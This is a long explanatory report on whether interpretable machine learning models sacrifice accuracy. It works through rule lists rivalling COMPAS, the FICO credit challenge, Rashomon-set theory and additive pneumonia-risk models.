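# Whether Interpretable AI Systems Lose Capability, and Whether People Would Prefer Them for Reasons Other Than Safety

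## What counts as an interpretable model, and how its cost is measured

A machine learning model is interpretable to the degree that a person can follow how it turns its inputs into an output. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others, such as the neural networks behind chatbots, perform billions of small calculations for each answer, which no one can follow by reading them. Many researchers assume that readable models must be weaker, but a smaller group has disputed this for more than two decades.

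The dispute raises two questions. One is whether a system that people can understand must be less capable than one they cannot, where capability means how well the system does its task. The other is whether users and buyers would choose understandable systems because they are more useful, with no appeal to safety. The answers can come apart, because people pay extra for some things and ignore others that are free. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, held that readable models predict worse and still expected doctors to prefer them: "In a choice between accuracy and interpretability, they'll go for interpretability." The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the reverse case. A free list of three rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score in wide use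 in American courts, and the justice system has kept moving towards proprietary scores anyway. So a finding that interpretability costs nothing would not show that anyone wants it, and a finding that it costs a good deal would not show that nobody will pay. (Writers on AI safety call a safety-related property that loses its developer money an alignment tax, and one that earns money an alignment windfall.)

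### Reading a model and reading an explanation of it

An interpretable model is one whose own structure lets a person follow how it reaches an output. Rudin doubts that any single test could identify such models, since what helps a doctor may not help a judge. In practice, builders restrict the model's form. For example, they may limit it to a handful of rules, or require that its estimate of risk never fall as a borrower's debts rise. For data in tables, they usually limit the number of terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

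An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS appears to be a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks outsiders could follow it if the company published it.

A post hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to account for an opaque model's output. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes the computation that produced that output.

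Suppose a bank scores applicants on a card. Everyone starts with 50 points. The bank takes off 10 for each late payment in the past two years and 15 if debts exceed 40 percent of income, adds 5 if the oldest account is more than ten years old, and lends to anyone with 30 or more. An applicant with two late payments, heavy debts and an old account gets 50 − 20 − 15 + 5 = 20, and the bank refuses. She can see why from the card, and if one of the late payments is a clerical error, she can see that correcting it would bring her to 30 and get her the loan. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as late payments and debt ratio. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO gives interpretability as a reason for this choice.

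Now suppose a second bank uses a large neural network, which also turns her down. To give her a reason, the bank runs thousands of applications through the network, records the decisions, and fits a small scorecard that imitates them. The scorecard agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, and in the scorecard her late payments led to the refusal. Her case could be among the 10 percent where the two disagree. A worse problem is that even where they agree, the network may have refused her for a different reason, perhaps the number of times she has applied for credit this year, which tends to go together with late payments. The scorecard would then match the network's decision but not how the network computed it, and she could pay every bill on time, apply again and still be refused.

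Rudin concludes from cases like this that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. That seems right for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but narrower statements about an opaque model can be exactly true. For example, the bank can rerun the network with $1,000 less debt on the form and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. If it does, the applicant knows one change that would have helped, but not how the network weighed the other information on the form.

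Post hoc explanation is attractive because it leaves the model unchanged and so, as Lipton notes, sacrifices no predictive performance. Breiman gives an early business example, in which a computer scientist used large neural networks to pick stocks for a money management company. To explain the networks to clients, the scientist fitted decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. Breiman reports the result as "Keeps them happy!" and took the story to show that interpretability can be "finessed". It also shows how a buyer might pay to understand a model and instead be shown a simpler one fitted to its inputs and outputs.

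Terminology varies between fields. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure, much as this report does, and reserves "explainability" for connecting that structure to existing scientific knowledge. Elsewhere, "explainable AI" often means post hoc explanation.

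### Following the whole and following the parts

Even when a model is fully visible, "following" it can mean two things. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The bank's scorecard is both. If it grew to 3,000 lines, each line would still make sense, but the scorecard would no longer be simulatable because no one could follow the whole sum. If a statistical blend of forty variables replaced "late payments", the scorecard might stay short, but that line would no longer have an intuitive meaning.

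So a model's family is a poor guide to whether it is interpretable. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a sprawling tree. Anybody can trace a single applicant through a tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions along every branch, but hardly anybody could describe the whole tree, because it has 1,024 endpoints.

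A reader can also understand the parts of a model correctly and still draw a false conclusion from them. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so the weight could mislead a reader about vaccines.

The distinction matters for measuring lost capability because one demand is much stricter than the other. Nobody will ever work through a language model with billions of parameters by hand, so such a model can be interpretable only if people can understand its parts.

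### What researchers have expected

Breiman gave the classic statement of the pessimistic view, that accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict" in prediction. He graded a single decision tree A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave a random forest, which grows fifty or a hundred trees with some randomness in each and combines their votes, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Breiman did see the value of a readable tree. After he showed a group of Colorado judges one about delays in criminal trials, he heard one judge tell another that the slowness of District N was no surprise. He still advised getting accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

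Richard Ngo had a similar expectation for advanced AI. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), he "strongly suspect[s]" that architectures designed for transparency will not compete with opaque ones. His forecast is about general-purpose systems, whereas Breiman worked with tables of medical and court data.

Rudin disagrees with both, calling it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A single counterexample would be enough to refute a claim of necessity, but Rudin goes further, reporting that years of work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance never turned up a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. The theoretical argument is that many datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, and that a large enough set probably contains an interpretable model.

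Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, accept the argument for structured data, where each column already means something, but object that machine learning brings its largest benefits elsewhere. Rudin has since also limited the argument's scope. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems, where identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems with a fixed answer, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Readable models are competitive on noisy problems, but complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which the essay classes as free of noise.

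Language does not fit this division well. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's own definition, yet large networks are still far better at it than any simple model. The theory is still consistent with this, because it also requires that simple models be able to approximate the complex ones closely. They apparently can when predicting rearrest, but nobody has found a short formula that comes close for English prose. On that reading, Rudin and Ngo may both be right about different tasks.

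*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports that Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks, expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be confusing. The somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes. Still stronger models have crisper concepts and become easier to understand until they reach roughly human performance, after which their concepts stay crisp but become alien. If this is right, capability and understandability rise together over an important range. The post offers little support beyond one example, in which Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Hubinger also warns that the whole account is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The pattern concerns how well researchers can study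 networks that weren't designed to be interpretable, so it does not contradict Ngo on what happens when someone does design for interpretability.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Grote and Buchholz say that a trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them. In arguments about interpretability, people use the word for at least three different claims.

People who describe a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy sometimes mean that the best model anyone has built for a task is opaque, which is often true. In Breiman's comparison on four datasets from a well-known contest between 18 methods, random forests came first on all four. But a comparison gives no information about models that weren't included, and Rudin complains that belief in the trade-off has discouraged researchers from trying to build interpretable models, as has an education in deep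 learning that leaves out interpretable methods.

Another claim is mathematical: adding a constraint cannot improve the best achievable fit to the training data. Take every model that a program could choose from, and keep only the readable ones. The best of those was already available before the cut. An unrestricted search could therefore have picked it, or something better. If F is the full set of models and G the readable part of it, then

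lowest training error in G ≥ lowest training error in F.

The two sides can be equal, but the readable side can never win. Rudin uses a formula that puts an explicit price on readability, by asking the computer to minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model).

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. It would add a third rule that cut the error from 34 to 32.5 percent, but it would leave out a fourth that only brought it down to 32, accepting half a point of extra error.

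No experiment could overturn that inequality, but a bank needs accuracy on new applicants, not on loans it has already made. Whether interpretable models do worse on new applicants is a separate, empirical question. A model flexible enough to memorise all 1,000 past borrowers will have a training error of zero, but it will also have memorised defaults caused by events that appear nowhere in the data, such as a divorce or a flood. It might be wrong on 28 percent of new applicants, while a short rule list that was wrong on 20 percent of the past borrowers is wrong on 21 percent of the new ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern, called overfitting, is very common. According to Rudin's 2025 essay, noise makes flexible models generalise poorly, so analysts who see the poor test results switch to simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well.

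People can also improve a model once they have read it. Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records, some from the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data, which improved performance more than any change of algorithm.

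A constraint can still make a model less accurate. A straight-line model of age and rearrest must show risk falling by the same amount every year. Actual risk falls and then levels off, so no amount of clean data will correct the model. In Breiman's results, the loss of accuracy varies widely between datasets. On a diabetes dataset, the single tree misclassified 25.3 percent of new cases and the forest 24.2 percent. On letter recognition, the error rates were 12.4 and 3.4 percent. These results roughly fit Rudin's distinction between noisy and noiseless problems, although a small dataset on types of glass, with error rates of 30.4 and 22.0 percent, fits it less well.

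The discussion printed with Breiman's paper contains a counterexample from industry. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring firm Fair, Isaac (now FICO), had built an additive scorecard with 27 characteristics, compared with the typical 15 or so. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and it beat the scorecards with fewer characteristics on samples from one, two and three years later. The added complexity therefore improved performance without making the scorecard opaque. Breiman replied that the firm's method was an exception.

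Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain definitions of fairness are incompatible. The inequality above is the closest result to a proof, but it applies only to training error. There is no agreed definition of interpretability, which a theorem about new cases would need.

### Measuring the cost

The interpretability cost of a system is what its builder gives up to make it understandable. It can be measured as the performance lost at equal compute (the amount of calculation that training takes) or as the extra compute needed for equal performance.

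Suppose an opaque model reaches 90 percent accuracy with 100 units of compute. An interpretable model reaches 87 percent with the same 100 units, and 90 percent with 400. Its cost is 3 percentage points of accuracy at equal compute, or four times the compute at equal accuracy.

Both figures describe the same pair of models, and which one matters more depends on the case. For a scorecard that trains in one second, taking four seconds instead is no burden, but losing 3 points of accuracy across 100,000 applications means 3,000 more wrong decisions. If an interpretable language model costs $100 million to train, matching the opaque model would cost another $300 million. If the interpretable model levels off at 89 percent however long it trains, no amount of extra compute will close the gap, so there is no extra-compute figure to report. Either figure may also be larger or smaller for large models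 than for small ones, so a single comparison cannot establish it for all sizes.

Both figures depend on how well the compared systems are built. The capability-interpretability frontier is the set of systems for which nobody can improve one property without worsening the other. A badly built interpretable model falls short of that frontier and makes the cost look larger than it has to be. Rudin makes this criticism of Breiman's trees. The 1984 algorithm that grew them chose one split at a time by rule of thumb, and may have missed better trees of the same size that computers of the time could not find. A weak opaque model makes the cost look too small.

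Finding the better tree takes extra computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports an "interpretability tax" in the form of significantly longer training for methods that search explicitly for small models. This tax does not fit the definition above, because all sixteen methods in the study count as interpretable and are compared only with each other, and the slower methods did not have to match the faster ones in accuracy.

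Neither measure includes human labour. Rudin, the strongest advocate of interpretable models cited here, acknowledges that building them can take considerable expertise and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it.

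## Predicting rearrest and loan default with short rules

The three rules that rival COMPAS came from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had compiled the records. Within two years, 46 percent of these people faced a new criminal charge, which is what "rearrest" means here. One of the lists that CORELS learned amounts to this:

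1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A hypothetical woman of 23 has two prior offences. The first rule does not apply to her because she is not a man, but the second does, so the list predicts rearrest. If she were 24 with the same record, none of the first three rules would apply and the list would predict no rearrest. She can work this out in her head, and her lawyer can object that one birthday should not matter so much.

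### How CORELS searches

CORELS starts from 13 yes-or-no facts about each person's age, sex and criminal record. A preparatory step combines these into about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". These conditions can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five.

CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest total under the formula given earlier, training error plus λ for each rule. The researchers set λ at 0.005 for the Florida data, so an extra rule had to correct about 31 mistakes among some 6,200 training cases to lower the total.

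Older methods choose one rule at a time and don't revise earlier choices. CORELS keeps track of partial lists and discards those that cannot lead to the best list. It can do this because the first matching rule settles a person's prediction, so later rules can't correct mistakes made by earlier ones. A partial list's mistakes plus its penalty are therefore the minimum total for any longer list that begins with the same rules.

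Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.350, and a partial list of three rules has already misclassified 34 percent of the training cases. Any list that starts with those three rules must score at least 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard the partial list and all its extensions, including more than 14,000 that add just two rules.

Other shortcuts work on the same principle. A rule that applies to fewer than 0.5 percent of people cannot reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. Two partial lists with the same rules in a different order classify the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate order. If 100 people have the same 13 facts but 40 of them were rearrested, any model that uses only those facts will make at least 40 mistakes, so CORELS can add those mistakes to the minimum in advance.

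Once no partial lists remain, CORELS has scored or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list it found is the best possible. In the experiments, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only lists built from these conditions and scored on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee how well the list will predict for new people or show how a different kind of model would do.

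### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy on new people by training CORELS ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the records. On average, its lists were correct for about 66.5 percent of the held-out people, and COMPAS was correct for about 66.0 percent. This difference is much smaller than the variation between tenths, which was nearly 2 percentage points. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been correct about 54 percent of the time.

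COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, including whether the defendant's parents separated and how often the defendant has moved house. The extra information doesn't seem to have improved its accuracy. Even when the researchers restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

The researchers also tried eight other methods, including random forests and boosting (which, like a forest, combines many small models), and found no statistically significant differences. This evidence is limited because those methods received the same coarse yes-or-no facts as CORELS. A random forest with exact ages and full criminal histories might have done better. The comparison also put COMPAS at somewhat of a disadvantage. COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10, but the researchers, following ProPublica, counted 5 or more as a yes and anything lower as a no. CORELS was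 also trained on people from the same county as its test cases, which gave it an advantage. The results support the claim that short rules match COMPAS at this cut-off in this county, but they don't rule out a more accurate model.

The methods did differ on a second task, predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and searched. Logistic regression and boosting were among the methods that detected the most weapons, but also among those with the most false alarms. CORELS detected fewer weapons and had relatively few false alarms. The better choice depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

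Readable rules also helped in the dispute over whether COMPAS was racially biased. ProPublica had argued in 2016 that it was, partly because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as risky more often than white ones. The CORELS lists produced almost the same pattern without using race, and a possible reason is visible in their rules, which use age and criminal history. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, had to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from outside before they could argue that it did not necessarily depend on race.

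A readable model can still be unfair. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) shows in a formal model that simplifying a prediction can itself turn a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. If this also happens in practice, simplifying a model can do harm that overall accuracy does not measure.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each applicant. It challenged researchers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain the predictions. About half of the applicants fell that far behind.

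A team centred on Duke University entered an additive model, which is longer than a rule list but can still be inspected. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and awards points within each group. An applicant whose "external risk estimate" is below 64, for example, gets 1.799 points towards default, while one whose estimate is 81 or above gets −1.094. The model turns each group's points into a probability of default, then weights and combines the ten probabilities into a final one. The team also required some inputs to move the predicted risk in only one direction, so a longer credit history, for instance, could never raise it.

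The results below are averages over ten tests, each on a different tenth of the data that was held out from training. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
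| Duke additive model | Team's cut-points | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | Team's cut-points | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | Team's cut-points | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | Original | 68.4% | 0.750 |

The Duke model was 0.6 of a percentage point more accurate than the best opaque models, but accuracy varied by about 2 points between tenths of the data, so this is a tie. With the same inputs, using an interpretable model lost almost no accuracy on this dataset.

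The opaque models did that well only after the Duke team had converted the raw numbers into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the external risk estimate is below 64. XGBoost normally chooses its own cut-points, so it is odd that ready-made ones improved its result by more than 2 points. Perhaps nobody had carefully tuned the version that used the raw numbers. Comparing the Duke model with opaque models that used the raw numbers would have exaggerated the advantage of the interpretable design, because much of the gain came from preparing the data.

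The winning entry, from IBM, was far shorter. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes it as two rules with three conditions each. It was 72 percent accurate, compared with about 74 percent for the best model of any kind, so it made roughly 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applications. When Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-learning method, it reached 71.1 percent accuracy but an AUC of only 0.621. A yes-or-no rule sorts applicants into two groups but cannot rank them within each group. A bank that only approves or refuses loans might accept that, but one that sets interest rates by risk would lose a good deal of useful information.

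### Why many models can tie

Breiman borrowed a name for such ties from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols, the Rashomon set is:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of a model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the extra error one will accept. If the best decision tree is wrong 30 percent of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong at most 31 percent of the time. Researchers usually measure these errors on the training data because they cannot observe the true errors.

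In seven of its ten training runs, CORELS produced a list whose second rule covered only ages 21 and 22, so it would predict no rearrest for the woman of 23 with two prior offences. The other three runs produced a list with an extra rule for ages 23 to 25, which would predict rearrest. Her prediction therefore depends on which training sample was used, even though the samples overlapped heavily and accuracy varied little between runs. *Systemizing Multiplicity* describes this kind of situation as one of equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour any of them.

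A large set of good models probably contains a simple one, which may be good news for anyone who wants a readable model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives the mathematics behind this claim. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 models are good, and that the simple ones are a random 526 of the 100,000. The chance that none of the simple models is good is 0.99 to the power of 526, or about 0.5 percent.

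The three researchers acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample. Good models are also usually much rarer than 1 in 100. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that even a large Rashomon set, with a margin of 5 percentage points, may contain only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of the models in its class, in which case a random draw would almost never find a good one.

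Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore prove a second result that does not rely on random draws. It assumes that every good complicated model has a simple model nearby, meaning one that makes similar predictions, and that models with similar predictions make similar errors. If the Rashomon set is also large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, it must include simple ones, and a larger set contains more of them.

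The argument depends largely on the assumption about nearby models. If a simple model makes almost the same predictions as the best complicated one, its error must be almost as low, however many other good models exist. A larger set of good models mainly means that there are more simple ones and that one is easier to find. The researchers concede that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

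The theorem's "simple" models also need not be readable. The paper lists known approximation results, including one for models that divide the inputs into blocks and make one constant prediction in each, much as a decision tree does. With 23 inputs, as in the FICO data, halving the guaranteed error would take 2²³ (about 8 million) times as many blocks. The theorem alone therefore does not guarantee a model short enough to fit on a card, although this is a worst case and the FICO results were far better than it would suggest.

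Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that when the Rashomon set was large, most standard methods tended to perform similarly, and simple, accurate models also existed. An analyst can therefore run several standard methods first and, if they perform similarly, has reason to look for a simple model. The rearrest and loan data both fit this pattern.

However, most researchers have computed Rashomon sets within a single model class F, such as decision trees. Even if a thousand trees match the best tree, they may all be worse than a neural network. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) addresses this by defining a set that spans several model classes and their settings, and approximates that set by sampling.

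### Noise as an explanation

The theory so far does not explain why good models should be plentiful in courts and banks. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that noise in the outcomes is the cause. Whether someone is rearrested depends partly on things like whether they find a job, which no one can determine from a record of past offences.

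Their argument begins with how noise affects a single model. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the variance of its errors, a measure of how much they fluctuate from case to case, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the outcomes raises the error rate to 26 percent and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Higher variance makes a finite sample a less reliable guide to which model is best and gives a complicated model more chances to look good by luck.

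In the remaining steps, as Rudin summarised them, overfitting leads analysts to choose a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class is good, so an even simpler model may also do well.

Semenova and colleagues prove some of these steps. In their setting, random flips always increase the variance. They also derive an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error. This limit rises with variance, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger gap. Under certain assumptions, they prove that good models make up a larger share of shallower complete decision trees than of deeper ones.

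The claim that analysts choose simpler models when data are noisy is about behaviour, and the researchers support it with a simulation. As they added noise to four datasets, standard cross-validation chose shallower trees. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They say that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments, not tight theoretical bounds. For any particular dataset, it remains a plausible conjecture that having many good models means that people can read at least one of them.

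Noise also cannot be the only cause of ties, since models may tie because a task is easy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares neural networks whose training differed only in random details, such as their starting weights. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, which have fairly clear labels, every network performed within a small margin of the best one. On harder datasets, the share of near-equal networks grew more gradually as the margin widened. This result does not contradict the noise argument, because it covers only networks that training produced, not all possible ones. But it weakens the practical test, because a tie among networks that read digits gives little reason to expect that a short list of rules could read them as well.

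### Hard outcomes, prepared inputs and costly searches

A sceptic could accept all these results and still think they show little about interpretability. If nobody can predict rearrest correctly much more than 66 percent of the time, a short list will tie with every other method. Rudin would largely agree, since she attributes the ties to noise herself, but she would add that many of the decisions that most affect people's lives are just as hard to predict. That is a good answer for a court choosing between COMPAS and a free list today, because the opaque model has no accuracy advantage to offset its opacity.

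Noise is a less convincing reason to expect short rules to keep matching complicated models, because how noisy an outcome is depends on what data the model has. Whether a defendant will find work may seem random given only age and prior offences, but much less so given data on a job offer. Angelino and colleagues expect predictions to improve as courts collect better data. Richer data might let complicated models predict better than short rules, although the long COMPAS questionnaire did not.

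A related problem is that each of FICO's 23 inputs already had a clear meaning, so the algorithm did not have to construct useful concepts itself. The original competition paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), points this out and adds that most methods tend to perform almost equally well on such data. People had done much of the work of constructing concepts before training began. A photograph consists of millions of numbers that mean little individually, so a model that takes photographs as input must do that work itself.

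One FICO input, the "external risk estimate", already combines several markers of risk into a single number. An applicant can see exactly how many points she lost because of it, but to learn why her estimate was low, she would have to ask whoever calculated it.

Banks, hospitals and courts hold a lot of data in this form, so the finding applies to many real decisions.

A good simple model may exist but be hard to find. Finding the single best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. CORELS's search also becomes harder as its lists get longer. On one of the New York datasets, lowering the penalty per rule from 0.04 to 0.0025 lengthened the best list from two rules to between six and ten and raised the total running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

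Twenty-seven minutes is a short wait for a model that a court may use for years, and newer methods take less time. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents a method that searches thoroughly over the first few questions in a tree, where a bad choice does the most damage, and uses a quick rule of thumb for the rest. This makes it faster, but it no longer guarantees finding the best tree.

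Heile and colleagues apply a similar idea to the whole Rashomon set. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, quickly estimates how good a tree could become after each possible question and drops the question if the estimate is too poor. It runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and, in their tests, regularly recovered almost all of the good trees. A user can then search those trees for one that meets another requirement, such as treating two groups more equally or leaving out an input that a judge considers improper.

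## Additive models for pneumonia risk, and tests across many datasets

The Duke team's entry in the FICO challenge was an additive model. In its basic form, this kind of model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values from the curves. Modern versions are among the most accurate models that people can still read, and in one well-known case, reading one exposed a dangerous error.

### How an additive model works

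With terms for pairs of inputs, an additive model has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

In a model of pneumonia deaths, E[y] is the probability that a patient dies. Each x_j is one fact about the patient, such as age, and the curve f_j converts it into points. Each f_jk gives points for a combination of two facts, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Every patient starts with the same score, β₀. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the scale on which the points add up. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

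The example below uses a hypothetical 86-year-old patient with a temperature of 41.6°C, whose points from the other curves add up to zero. The points for age and fever are close to those in the published model described in the next part, and the pair term is invented.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score (a 10% risk) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 |
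| Total | −0.80 |

A total of −0.80 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.80), or about 31 percent. For a 45-year-old patient with the same fever, the age curve gives −0.27, and if the pair term is zero, the total is −1.47, or about 19 percent. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed to the total and disagree with any of those contributions.

A model that adds up the effects of single variables and pairs cannot fully capture a risk that arises only when three factors occur together, whereas a neural network might. Any loss of accuracy should therefore come mainly from missing such combinations.

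Boosting is one way to fit the curves. The program starts with every curve flat, so every patient has the same predicted risk, say 11 percent. A patient who died has an error of 0.89, and one who survived has an error of −0.11. The program fits a very small decision tree to these errors, using only age. If patients over 67 died more often than predicted, the tree may split there, and the program slightly raises the age curve above 67 and slightly lowers it below. It then recalculates the errors and does the same for the next input, cycling through all the inputs many times. Because each tree uses one input, all the trees for age add up to a single age curve. XGBoost also sums small trees, but each of its trees can mix several inputs, so the total doesn't separate into one curve per input.

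After fitting a curve for each variable, the program ranks all pairs of variables by how well they explain the remaining errors and adds the best few. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this type. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) names the open-source package InterpretML as its standard implementation.

### What the pneumonia curves revealed

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered the neural networks too risky for patients and used logistic regression.

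Their reason was a rule that another program had learned from the data, that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

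Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. It covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients a large hospital would readmit within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and nearly 300,000 patients. These are the AUCs on the test patients:

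| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a form of boosting) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small, and some could be due to chance, since there were only roughly 470 deaths among the test patients. The table contains no neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, describes the additive model as equal to the best of the 1990s networks. On these two tasks, the readable model seems to have lost little or no performance compared with the opaque methods of the time.

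Part of the additive model's gain over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges, such as ages 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The finished pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no patients in that range. Hospital staff had apparently recorded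 every normal heart rate as zero.

An expert can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Training shifts each curve to average zero across patients, so removing one doesn't change the average prediction. Retraining without the asthma input would be less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

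Caruana and colleagues say their model makes this kind of editing possible, but they do not report that a hospital edited the model and then used it to treat patients. The edit also requires knowledge from outside the data. Almost all asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, so a doctor can see from the curve that something is wrong but not how high the true risk is.

### Why a test score would have missed the error

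Testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. Suppose 1,000 of them had asthma and 50 died, but 200 would have died if they had been sent home. A model that predicts a 5 percent risk for this group looks exactly right, even though it is dangerous to use. A corrected model that predicts 20 percent appears to overstate the risk fourfold, and its AUC would probably be lower.

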